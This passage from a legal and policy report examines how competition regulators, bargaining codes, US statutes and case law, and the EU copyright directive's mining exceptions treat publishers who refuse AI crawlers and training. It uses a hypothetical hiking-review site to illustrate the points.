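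Google then accepted binding commitments on how it would negotiate. In March 2024 the authority fined it another €250 million for breaking several of them. In one breach, Google had used publishers' content in Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, without telling them or the authority. Until Google introduced Google-Extended in September 2023, publishers could not refuse this use without affecting how their articles appeared in other Google services. The authority objected that Google had left publishers unable to negotiate over this use, but it did not decide whether a chatbot's use of articles needs a licence under Article 15.

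By then Google reported licences with 280 French publishers, worth tens of millions of euros a year. German publishers had acquired much the same right under Article 15 but did less well. Corint Media, VG Media's successor, asked Google for €420 million for 2022 and in 2023 accepted €3.2 million a year as a provisional payment, plus a one-off sum for earlier use. The French authority was willing to treat a free licence as an abuse, which probably explains much of the difference. The French payments are therefore better evidence that competition law is effective than that the property right is.

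### Bargaining codes in Australia and Canada

Australia regulated negotiations between platforms and news businesses rather than creating a property right. Under its 2021 bargaining code, the treasurer can designate a platform, which then has to negotiate with registered news businesses. If the talks fail, each side submits a final offer and an arbitrator picks one. Because the arbitrator cannot choose a figure in between and will tend to reject an extreme offer, both sides have a reason to make moderate offers.

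Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, and Facebook blocked news there for about a week in February 2021. The government then agreed that the treasurer would consider a platform's voluntary deals before designating it under the code. Google and Facebook signed more than 30 such deals. Rod Sims, who headed the competition regulator that designed the code, estimated that they were worth more than A$200 million a year, although the terms are secret.

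In March 2024, Meta, Facebook's owner, announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. The treasurer had still not designated any platform, and designating Meta might have led it to drop news again. In December 2024 the government instead proposed a charge that large platforms could reduce by paying publishers. Platforms would owe the charge whether or not they carried news, so they could not avoid it by dropping news.

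Meta had already carried out such a threat in Canada. The country's Online News Act of June 2023 required the largest platforms to bargain with news businesses, and on 1 August Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram there. A year later the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated that the country's news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two services and 43% across all social media. Almost a third of local outlets had stopped posting on social media. Google kept news on its services and agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation.

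A law requiring platforms to pay for content works only if a platform would lose more by dropping the content than by paying for it. Facebook could do without news, but a search engine that returned none would be noticeably worse. On this reasoning, requiring AI companies to pay would help publishers of recent news, which a chatbot has to retrieve to answer questions about current events, more than publishers of general reference material that many other sites also cover.

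### Large publishers and large platforms

One objection to all these laws is that they reward publishers who were already strong. The Australian code excluded news businesses with annual revenue below A$150,000, and Facebook refused deals with the public broadcaster SBS and with The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics. Small papers sometimes did better by bargaining as a group, as Australian regional newspapers did when the competition regulator allowed it. The trail site would have received nothing under any of these laws, because its reviews are not news.

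Another objection is that payment rules entrench the platforms they are meant to restrain, because a new search engine cannot afford the C$100 million a year that Google can. The Canadian and Australian rules addressed this by applying only to platforms with a clear bargaining advantage over publishers. The German and Spanish laws also covered small services, which were least able to negotiate or pay. But even rules that exempt small services can make publishers dependent on Google's payments, which gives them some reason to want Google to remain profitable.

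Like the court rulings, these laws came too late to explain why search engines obey robots.txt, but they changed who paid whom, at least in France, Australia and Canada. This supports a narrower version of the premise that law settled the terms for search. Laws brought some publishers money once regulators dealt with what publishers would lose by refusing, but brought in little when they only added to publishers' rights to refuse.

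### Britain separates AI answers from search

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, first addressed what publishers lose if they refuse to let Google use their content for AI, and postponed the question of whether they should be paid for it. On 10 October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the CMA write rules for Google alone and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. Google handles more than 90% of British searches, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*.

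Until June 2026, a site could keep its text out of AI Overviews by forbidding Google to show excerpts. But this also removed the excerpt from the site's ordinary listing, which is roughly what Google had done to Springer's four sites in 2014. The CMA's final rules, in the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of 3 June 2026, are meant to break this link:

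- Google has to let publishers withhold content from training and grounding, both in search features such as AI Overviews and in products outside search such as Gemini.
- For grounding in search, publishers must be able to refuse for a single directory or page.
- Google may not penalise a site for refusing, for example by ranking it lower in ordinary results.
- Google may not get around a refusal by acquiring the same content from another source.
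- Google has to credit sources clearly and give publishers figures on how people engage with their content in AI features.

The notice covers "any party that makes content available on the web", so the trail site has the same rights as the Financial Times. It applies to what Google shows people in the United Kingdom, wherever the publisher is. Most of the rules took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until March 2027 to offer the control for single pages, and the order runs until October 2030.

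Google opposed several of these rules. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) reports Google's argument that control over single pages would require constant re-crawling and would confuse users. The CMA saw no evidence of the extra crawling, and Google later accepted that it could build the control in nine months.

Publishers also wanted separate controls for refusing training and grounding in products outside search. Google called this free-riding, because a publisher could stay in Gemini's answers to get visitors while withholding the training material that makes those answers possible. The CMA did not require separate controls, so Google-Extended can still cover both uses.

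Many publishers asked the CMA to make Google split Googlebot into one crawler for search and another for AI, which they expected would make it easier to check what Google was doing. Cloudflare also asked for this at the time. The CMA thought that separate crawlers and better controls would be about equally effective, but that crawling the whole web a second time would cost Google and site owners much more. It also pointed out that a page fetched by the search crawler could still reach an AI model inside Google, so someone would have to monitor Google's internal systems in either case. Microsoft, which also runs a mixed-purpose crawler, called separation disproportionate too.

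That reasoning makes the CMA's inspections very important. Publishers had asked for an independent audit at the outset, but the CMA decided to rely on reports from Google, every six months in the first year and normally once a year after that. If it has doubts, it can demand evidence or commission an outside review. Google does not have to remove content that its models have already learned from. It may also keep using open-source datasets, even if they contain pages whose owners have refused such use. If a public archive has copied the trail site's reviews, the ban on acquiring them elsewhere may not protect them.

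The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research organisation, objected that the order would require Google to get publishers' consent for grounding while other AI developers had to follow only copyright law. The difference is defensible as long as a site can refuse the other developers without losing its search visitors. If ChatGPT ever supplied most of a site's readers, the same argument would justify applying the rule to OpenAI.

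In its comments on the draft rules, Alissa Cooper's Knight-Georgetown Institute raised the opposite worry, predicting that the CMA's whole package would barely change market shares in search (KGI, 2026). It therefore considered the publisher rule an important way to limit the effects of continued dominance.

### The American search case

An American court has done more about Google's dominance but less about publishers. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, largely by paying phone and browser makers to make it the default search engine. At a hearing on remedies in May 2025, Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, testified that Google's search division could train its AI products on pages whose owners had refused training through Google-Extended. Those refusals did bind the group that built Gemini. The CMA's order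 covers training, including the fine-tuning of models used in search, so it addresses this gap for people in Britain.

The US government also asked for a publisher opt-out, but Judge Mehta declined to order one in September 2025. The violation he had found concerned Google's distribution contracts, and publishers' complaints were at most a side issue in the case. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which may include AI companies. Both sides appealed. If the order eventually produces several strong search engines, which could take many years, publishers may regain the bargaining power that Robin Berjon thinks they had before Google dominated search. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, sued Google over AI Overviews in the same month as the ruling.

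### A refusal that still costs visitors

Google began testing a control that gives site owners a choice over AI features in search on the day the CMA published its order, and by 31 August it had extended the control to sites worldwide (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*). No British rule required that extension, and the CMA can punish Google only for what it shows people in Britain. Site owners in other countries still gained the choice because of the CMA's order.

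Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* promises that sites can refuse to have their pages used in its AI features without affecting their ranking in ordinary results. It also warns that they will get no traffic from those features if they refuse. That is hard to avoid, since Google can't easily link to a page as the source of an answer without using the page. Google says AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users.

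If the trail site refuses, it keeps its ordinary listing, but often below an AI answer that draws on and links to other hiking sites. This is the problem of the ten newspapers again, within the results page. The CMA's rules separate AI answers from search, but readers see both on one screen. Several publishers told the CMA that this might make them feel unable to refuse, and some wanted it to move straight to payment terms. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen argued for compulsory licensing because they believed Google's bargaining power had undermined publishers' rights under Article 15. The CMA expects the control to strengthen publishers' bargaining position and has promised further measures on "a fair exchange of value" if necessary.

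What a site loses by refusing depends on how many visitors AI answers send. Google first published click data for these features on 1 December 2026, two days before the British deadline. It claims that half of the sites that appear in AI features every day get a higher click-through rate there than from search overall (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*).

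A click-through rate covers only people who saw a link to the site, so it cannot show how many would have clicked on an ordinary result if there had been no AI answer above it. PPC Land's *Google touts billions of weekly AI search clicks as CTR data drops* compares an earlier version of Google's claim with independent measurements, which found sharp falls in clicks on results pages with AI answers. The claim and the measurements can both be true. In that case, AI answers might reduce a publisher's visitors overall, and refusing to appear in them might reduce its visitors further.

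This difficulty applies mainly to companies that run a large search engine. A site that refuses OpenAI's or Anthropic's training crawler keeps its place in Google's search results, and the newspapers that Zhao and Berman studied seem to have lost only a modest share of their visits. The experience with search therefore gives little reason to think that publishers would lose too much by refusing to let most AI companies train on their content.

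### The European investigation

The European Commission opened a competition case against Google in December 2025. It is concerned that Google may have used publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them properly or letting them refuse, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*. The Commission is also examining whether this disadvantaged rival AI developers. Google replied that the complaint "risks stifling innovation", as quoted in heise's *EU opens proceedings against Google*.

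Such a case has no legal deadline, and Google has kept expanding the features in the meantime. AI Overviews reached France on 22 July 2026, more than a year after Germany and Spain. Google's long dispute with the French authority is a likely reason for the delay, which French publishers may have welcomed more than French readers did. By the end of October, five French publishers' associations had complained to the Commission with evidence from the launch, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. The Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

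The EU also has a faster instrument, the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. On 23 July the Commission found that Google had broken the Act by ranking its own shopping, flight and hotel services above those of competitors. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, puts the fine at €460 million, or 0.13% of the parent company's turnover, and notes that the finding does not cover AI Overviews. The competition case therefore remains the Commission's main route to a ruling on AI answers.

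In August the Commission asked publishers whether Google's new opt-out is useful to them. The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that the questionnaire covers whether they plan to use it and the commercial factors behind their choice. The reasons matter because the number of opt-outs alone would be hard to interpret. If few publishers opt out, Google can argue that they are content with AI answers, while publishers can argue that they are trapped. Google has to give the CMA data on how many sites use its controls, but those figures will be equally ambiguous. A trial would be more informative. If a few hundred randomly chosen sites left AI Overviews for two months while comparable sites stayed in, regulators would learn what sites lose by opting out, from a much larger sample than the four websites Springer used in 2014.

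## What ignoring a refusal means in United States law

No American statute lets a site owner opt out of AI training, and Judge Mehta declined to create such a right even against Google. If a developer ignores a refusal, the owner therefore has to sue under laws written for other disputes. Under state law, the owner can claim breach of contract or trespass. Federal law prohibits computer hacking, bypassing digital locks, and copyright infringement, though fair use is a defense to infringement. Apart from copyright, these laws mostly concern how a crawler got a page rather than whether a developer can train on it.

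### Contract

A visitor who ticks a box to accept a site's terms has made a contract. Terms behind a link at the foot of a page bind only visitors who knew about them, or should have noticed them, and who then did something that showed agreement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this test in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* in 2014 and ruled that a shopper was not bound by terms he had never opened.

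A website's posted terms may bind a crawler's operator who knows about them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, enforced posted terms against a company that queried a database of domain names every day. Verio admitted that it knew the terms and kept querying the database anyway. A site owner can give a developer the same knowledge by writing to it. A robots.txt refusal is harder to enforce as a contract, because it doesn't offer a bargain and a developer whose crawler ignores it has hardly accepted one. At most, the refusal is evidence that the developer knew the owner objected.

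Even a valid contract may not help a website, because the Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that protect essentially the same rights as copyright. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued an Israeli company that scrapes public posts and sells them. X's users own the copyright in their posts, so X relied on its terms of service. Judge William Alsup dismissed the claim. He reasoned that X was trying to create a private copyright system, in which it could forbid copying that copyright law allows and charge for posts it didn't own. The Second Circuit ruled similarly in 2022 against Genius, a lyrics site that accused Google of copying its transcriptions.

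Other courts follow a 1996 decision from the Seventh Circuit in Chicago, which enforced a promise not to copy. The court reasoned that a contract binds only those who agree to it, while copyright binds everyone. The result can therefore depend on where the owner sues. Courts everywhere are more likely to enforce promises about something other than copying, such as a promise not to use automated software.

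Reddit's users, like X's, own what they post. According to a later complaint by Reddit (2025), the company sued Anthropic in a San Francisco court in June 2025 for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass and unfair competition, but not for copyright infringement.

### Trespass

A server owner who sues a crawler's operator for trespass has to show that the operator interfered with the server deliberately and without permission, and that the interference did harm. A robots.txt refusal helps to show the lack of permission, but not the harm. California's Supreme Court has required proof of harm since 2003, and X's trespass claim against Bright Data failed on that point.

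AI crawlers may make harm easier to prove. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that its bandwidth for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of scrapers. The trail site's owner has a real claim if a crawler's requests crash the site, but probably has none if the crawler takes one review a minute, whatever the developer does with the reviews.

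### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, forbids people to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed the access they have. For years, companies argued that anyone who broke a website's terms violated the statute. The Supreme Court made that argument much harder in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a Georgia police sergeant had looked up a license plate in a police database for money. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. It compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down, but left open in a footnote whether a written policy can restrict access or only a technical measure can.

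The leading case on public web pages is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit. LinkedIn blocked hiQ's software and sent a letter demanding that it stop. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ had probably not broken the CFAA, because anyone could open the pages. If a letter and a block did not make the access unauthorised, a line in robots.txt is very unlikely to. The ruling was preliminary, and other appeals courts don't have to follow it.

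hiQ still lost in the end. It had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement, and in November 2022 the trial judge ruled that it had broken the agreement by scraping. The following month hiQ consented to a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop.

The analysis changes when a site requires a login. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures had violated the CFAA by continuing to enter password-protected accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account holders had agreed. But a private plaintiff usually also has to prove at least $5,000 in losses that the statute covers. In July 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had broken the CFAA by accessing part of Ryanair's website. The judge set the verdict aside six months later because Ryanair had not proved enough loss. The trail site's owner could easily fail for the same reason.

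### Digital locks

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998 with pirated films and music in mind. Section 1201 of the act makes it unlawful to circumvent a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure qualifies if people normally have to supply information, such as a password, or go through a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and most courts don't accept fair use as a defence.

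Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET, IGN and PCMag, argued that its robots.txt files were such a measure and that OpenAI had circumvented them. On 15 December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan rejected both arguments. According to an extract from the ruling on Barry Sookman's blog (2025), he reasoned that a crawler doesn't have to supply or do anything to open a page listed in robots.txt, and can get it "without taking any affirmative step other than impertinently disregarding the request". OpenAI had therefore ignored an instruction without circumventing anything. This is the ruling in which he compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign. According to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI* (2025), Stein also held that copyright law overrode the publisher's claim for unjust enrichment, but he let other claims continue, including one for contributory copyright infringement.

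Ziff Davis tried again with new allegations about how OpenAI understood robots.txt, what the industry normally did, and how OpenAI had changed GPTBot's treatment of the files. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to allow the amendment. Under this ruling, robots.txt doesn't become an access control just because most large companies' training crawlers obey it.

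An older case points slightly the other way. In 2007 a Pennsylvania judge accepted that robots.txt could count as an access control for pages in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, because the archive's own software withheld pages whenever a site's file disallowed access. The judge limited this finding to the facts of the case, and no comparable software blocks GPTBot from the trail site.

### The suits over Google's results

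A scraper can also take a site's content from Google without ever visiting the site. SerpApi sends Google automated searches disguised as those of ordinary users and sells the results. Google tries to block these searches with SearchGuard, which, as internetcases explains, uses small scripts and puzzles to tell people from software. Reddit sued SerpApi and its customer Perplexity in October 2025, and Google sued SerpApi two months later. Both plaintiffs relied on section 1201, with opposite results so far.

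PPC Land reported that on 20 July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in California, dismissed Google's claims on two grounds. First, where a results page contained nothing protected by copyright, SearchGuard was not guarding a copyrighted work, and Google could not bring that claim again. Second, where a page did contain protected material, such as licensed pictures in the fact boxes beside the results, Google had not plausibly alleged that the pictures' owners had authorised SearchGuard, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*.

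In August, Google added licence terms to its complaint (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*) and dropped its arguments about Google Shopping and Maps. The remaining case depended on three contracts, according to Rijo's *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* (2026). The judge dismissed the amended complaint too on 9 November (Novaknown, 2026, *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time*) and gave Google until 30 November to amend it again.

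Reddit did better before Judge Paul Engelmayer in Manhattan, who held on 31 July 2026 that SearchGuard controls access to copyrighted works. He also held that Reddit could sue over the circumvention of SearchGuard even though it doesn't own its users' posts, since Section 1201 lets anyone injured by a violation sue. Engelmayer distinguished Google's case because Reddit's licensing agreement with Google prohibits specific uses, whereas Google had asserted only in general terms that it held licences, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit’s DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026). The agreement also requires Google to delete posts that users remove.

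Engelmayer dismissed other parts of the case. Section 1201 separately bans selling tools that defeat controls on copying, as opposed to access. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) explains that this ban didn't cover SearchGuard because SearchGuard doesn't control what people do with content once they have it. Engelmayer also dismissed the claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition. Reddit now has to prove its allegations, and no appeals court has considered either case.

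The trail site's owner probably couldn't make the same claim as Reddit. Google indexed the site by crawling it, and no contract makes SearchGuard the owner's protective measure as well as Google's. A challenge that the owner installs on the trail site itself would avoid this problem, because the owner wrote the reviews and can authorise measures to protect them.

Publishers are now bringing section 1201 claims directly against model developers. Canadian news publishers included circumvention claims in a suit against Anthropic in October 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

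Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, thinks these suits misuse the statute. *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* (Masnick, 2026) describes them as attempts to charge for access to the open web that target AI companies but also lock out everyone else. He finds Google's suit especially galling because Google built its business by scraping other people's sites.

### Fair use

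An owner who cannot win a claim over access can still sue for copyright infringement, and the developer will usually argue that training is fair use. Trial judges in San Francisco decided the two best-known of these cases in the same week of June 2025.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books Anthropic had used to train Claude. Judge Alsup, who had also decided X's case against Bright Data, called the training "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries and kept them as a permanent collection, and he held that this was a separate use that was not fair. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. Mills reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026. The settlement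 ended the case, so no appeals court will review Alsup's ruling on training.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he thought that training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the ones it learned from. The 13 authors lost because they had offered no useful evidence of this. Alsup had rejected the same theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write produces more competing authors. Chhabria also considered Meta's downloads from pirate libraries together with the training they were for, whereas Alsup would have judged them separately.

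The only appeals court ruling on AI training so far came on 29 September 2026, in a case about Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross's contractors used thousands of these headnotes to write about 25,000 training memos, each containing a legal question and passages from judgments that answered it well or badly. The finished system showed users only passages from public judgments. In 2025, the trial judge reversed his earlier view and ruled that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair use (Bibas, 2025, *Memorandum Opinion*).

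The Third Circuit agreed. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), it held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had copied them to build a direct competitor "for a highly similar purpose". *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the reasoning factor by factor. Ross argued that its users never saw a headnote, but the court looked at the purpose of the training and found the use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its questions from about ten million judgments that anyone may copy. Using the headnotes was merely quicker, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

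Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), from the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, argues that developers of generative AI should be worried. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. It also argues that the headnotes should have had no protection under the merger doctrine, which leaves wording free to copy when there are very few ways to express an idea. The court stressed that Ross's system was not generative. A company that trained on trail reviews to sell a rival trail guide would be in much the same position as Ross, unlike the developer of a general chatbot trained on the same reviews along with billions of other pages.

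### Whether a refusal affects fair use

None of these three cases involved a robots.txt file. In a 1994 case about a rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court held that being refused permission does not count against fair use, because a fair use needs no permission. Under that rule, a `Disallow: /` line should make little difference to whether training on the review is fair.

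How a company gets access to the works matters more, though it is unclear how much. According to Brinsa, a footnote in the Ross opinion describes how the start-up tried to get into Westlaw. It used an investor's login after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms, one employee posed as a lawyer in solo practice, and another used a student account. The court held that this weighed against Ross to whatever extent good faith still matters, and the Supreme Court had doubted in 2021 that it matters at all. The U.S. Copyright Office was firmer in a May 2025 report, which concluded that knowingly training on pirated or illegally accessed works should weigh against fair use but not settle the question by itself.

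*Bartz* is the strongest evidence that access can matter, because Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over how it obtained books even though it had won on how it used them. But the analogy with crawling is loose, because a pirate library has no right to distribute its books, while the trail site's own server sends the review to any crawler that requests it.

A refusal could also support a claim of market harm, because a publisher that blocks crawlers and sells access can argue that unpaid training deprives it of a licence fee. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for training data against Ross. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees, largely because the argument is circular, as Judge Jones had pointed out in Field's case against Google.

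### One review behind four obstacles

Suppose an AI developer wants to train a model on the trail site's 400 reviews. Its crawler works slowly enough not to harm the server, so the owner has no trespass claim. However the owner tried to keep the crawler out, the owner can sue for copyright infringement and the developer can plead fair use. The other claims depend on which method the owner used.

| Obstacle | Breach of contract | Hacking (CFAA) | Circumvention (section 1201) |
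|---|---|---|---|
| A robots.txt refusal | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Terms linked from every page | Only if the developer knew of them, and copyright law may override them | Probably not | Probably not |
| A free account, which the developer opens | Yes, though copyright law may override part of it | Doubtful until the owner closes the account | Probably not |
| A paywall, which the developer defeats | Only if the developer accepted the terms | Probably | Probably |

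If robots.txt is the only barrier, the owner has to rely on copyright and register the reviews before suing. If the owner registers them after the copying has begun, statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work are unavailable, and the owner has to prove an actual loss or show which of the developer's profits came from the reviews. Either amount is likely to be tiny for 400 pages among billions.

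Posted terms strengthen the owner's case only if the owner can show that the developer knew about them. A letter to the developer would show this, and a developer that kept crawling after receiving it would be in a similar position to Verio. In California, the developer could still argue, as Bright Data did, that only copyright law can give the owner the control over copying set out in the terms.

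The login affects the contract claim most, because the developer has to accept the terms to get an account. If the terms prohibit automated collection, the developer has broken them much as hiQ did. The CFAA claim is weaker than it looks, because the owner's system let the developer in, and under *Van Buren* a forbidden purpose doesn't make permitted access unlawful. If the owner closes the account and the developer opens another under a false name, the case starts to resemble *Power Ventures*. Section 1201 probably still doesn't apply, because most courts that have considered the question hold that entering a working password is not circumvention.

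Section 1201 is most likely to apply when a crawler defeats the paywall. If each review counts as a separate act of circumvention, damages for 400 reviews would be between $80,000 and $1 million, and the owner wouldn't have to prove any loss. A court might instead treat the whole collection as one act. The outcome also depends on how the paywall works. Some sites send the full text to every visitor and use a script to cover it. A crawler that doesn't run scripts gets the text without doing anything special, and the developer could argue that the case is like *Ziff Davis*. A developer that buys a subscription and then copies everything has, as at the login stage, broken a contract but not circumvented a technical measure.

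If the developer takes the reviews from Common Crawl's archive, it has never visited the site, so the site's obstacles give the owner no claim against it, and the owner can rely only on copyright.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would give refusals more force or tell owners when they have something to complain about.

| Bill | Introduced | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| COPIED Act | July 2024, again in April 2025 | Forbids training without consent on works that carry digital information about their origin |
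| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | July 2025 | Lets people sue companies that use their personal data or copyrighted works without express prior consent |
| TRAIN Act | November 2024, again in July 2025 | Lets copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer trained on their works |
| CLEAR Act | February 2026 | Requires developers to notify the Copyright Office of the copyrighted works they trained on |

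None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would replace the present uncertainty with an opt-in rule. The COPIED Act is more relevant to preference signals because it would attach a legal duty to a machine-readable mark, though that mark would be inside the file and not in robots.txt.

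The White House, by contrast, took the view in its March 2026 legislative recommendations that training on copyrighted material is lawful, but it advised Congress to leave the question to the courts. Ross had cited a Justice Department statement on AI to the Third Circuit. Thomson Reuters said the statement did not support Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, and the court ruled against Ross anyway.

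California has gone further than Congress on disclosure. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. The summary doesn't have to list individual websites, so the owner of the trail site won't learn from it whether the data includes the site's reviews.

### What the law leaves to barriers

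American law gives owners a strong reason to build barriers. Publishing a refusal gets an owner almost nothing in court, while putting the same page behind a login or a paywall adds claims that don't depend on fair use. Patricia Bellia warned of something close to this in 2004. The barriers hurt readers, as well as owners who depend on search traffic and so can't require a login.

Under Engelmayer's ruling, a script that most readers never notice may count as an access control. The trail site could then stay open to hikers and still have a claim under section 1201 against a scraper that defeats the script. That would give owners much of what they wanted from robots.txt, but it would also bind the scrapers whom most people would like to protect. A historian who got around the script to archive the reviews could not rely on fair use in most courts. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions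 every three years, but the present ones for text and data mining cover academic research on films and e-books, not websites. It is hard to predict whether other courts will follow Engelmayer, since Gonzalez Rogers dismissed a claim about the same software eleven days earlier, though on different grounds.

If the owner lets Googlebot in for search and Google also trains on the ridge path review, Google has not bypassed a technical barrier and, unless it agreed to terms, has not breached a contract. Google's public promise to honour refusals may then be more useful to the owner than the refusal itself. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive people about their practices, and has often done so over broken privacy promises. Some state courts also enforce a promise that someone has reasonably relied on. Nobody has yet tested either route with an AI training opt-out.

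## Opting out under European Union law

In the European Union, a robots.txt refusal can turn otherwise lawful copying into copyright infringement, whereas in the United States it adds almost nothing to a site owner's legal case. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone may copy web pages for automated analysis unless the rightholder objects, and online objections should be in a form that software can read. The legislature therefore decided that silence permits copying, while engineers at the IETF had not wanted to decide what silence means. The directive does not specify a format for objections, and courts disagree about which ones count.

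### Two exceptions for mining

*Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns and trends. Software normally has to copy a page before analysing it, so mining needs either permission or an exception. The directive provides two such exceptions, which member states had to write into national law by June 2021.

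| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives | Anyone, including companies |
| For what purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Condition on access | Lawful access | Lawful access |
| Can the rightholder refuse? | No | Yes |
| Can a contract forbid it? | No | Yes |
| How long the copier may keep copies | As long as the research needs them, including to check results | As long as the mining needs them |

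A research organisation has to be non-profit, reinvest its profits in research or have a public-interest mission. A company with decisive influence over it may not get preferential access to the results. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that states need not compensate rightholders for research mining, because the legislators expected the mining to do little harm. Article 4 does not provide for payment either, so a rightholder who wants money from an AI company has to opt out first and then sell a licence.

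Lawful access can come through a subscription, an open licence, or a page that anyone can open. A crawler has lawful access to the trail site's public reviews, but not to reviews behind a paywall that its operator hasn't paid to enter. This condition gives rightholders some control even over researchers. A journal can't stop a subscribing university from mining its articles, but it can decide whether to sell the subscription. Szkalej (2025), in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining?*, argues that the condition can force researchers to ask for permission, which the exception was supposed to make unnecessary.

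### Whether plain language is machine-readable

Article 4 stops applying once a work's rightholder has expressly refused the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". Lawyers call such a refusal a rights reservation. Among the five national versions Lawenda compares, German law recognises a reservation for online works only if it is machine-readable, Polish law also requires metadata, and Slovak law requires no particular form.

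In the best-known dispute, the German stock photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit association that had included one of his pictures in a free dataset. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) puts the dataset at 5.85 billion image-text pairs. LAION published links to the pictures, but it had first downloaded the pictures to check that the descriptions matched. Kneschke's picture came from a photo agency's website, and the dispute is about a sentence in the site's terms that prohibited automated programs. According to SAA, a European body for audiovisual authors, LAION argued that such terms are not machine-readable.

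The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception, which applied even though companies used the dataset commercially. Kneschke's objection therefore made no difference. The court also suggested, although its decision didn't depend on this, that an objection in plain language might be machine-readable. It thought that letting developers build ever better language models was inconsistent with excusing them from using such models to read an objection.

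The legal scholar João Pedro Quintais considers that remark contrary to recital 18 of the directive, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. But the recital can support either side, because it requires opt-outs for online content to be machine-readable and includes a website's terms and conditions among its examples of machine-readable means.

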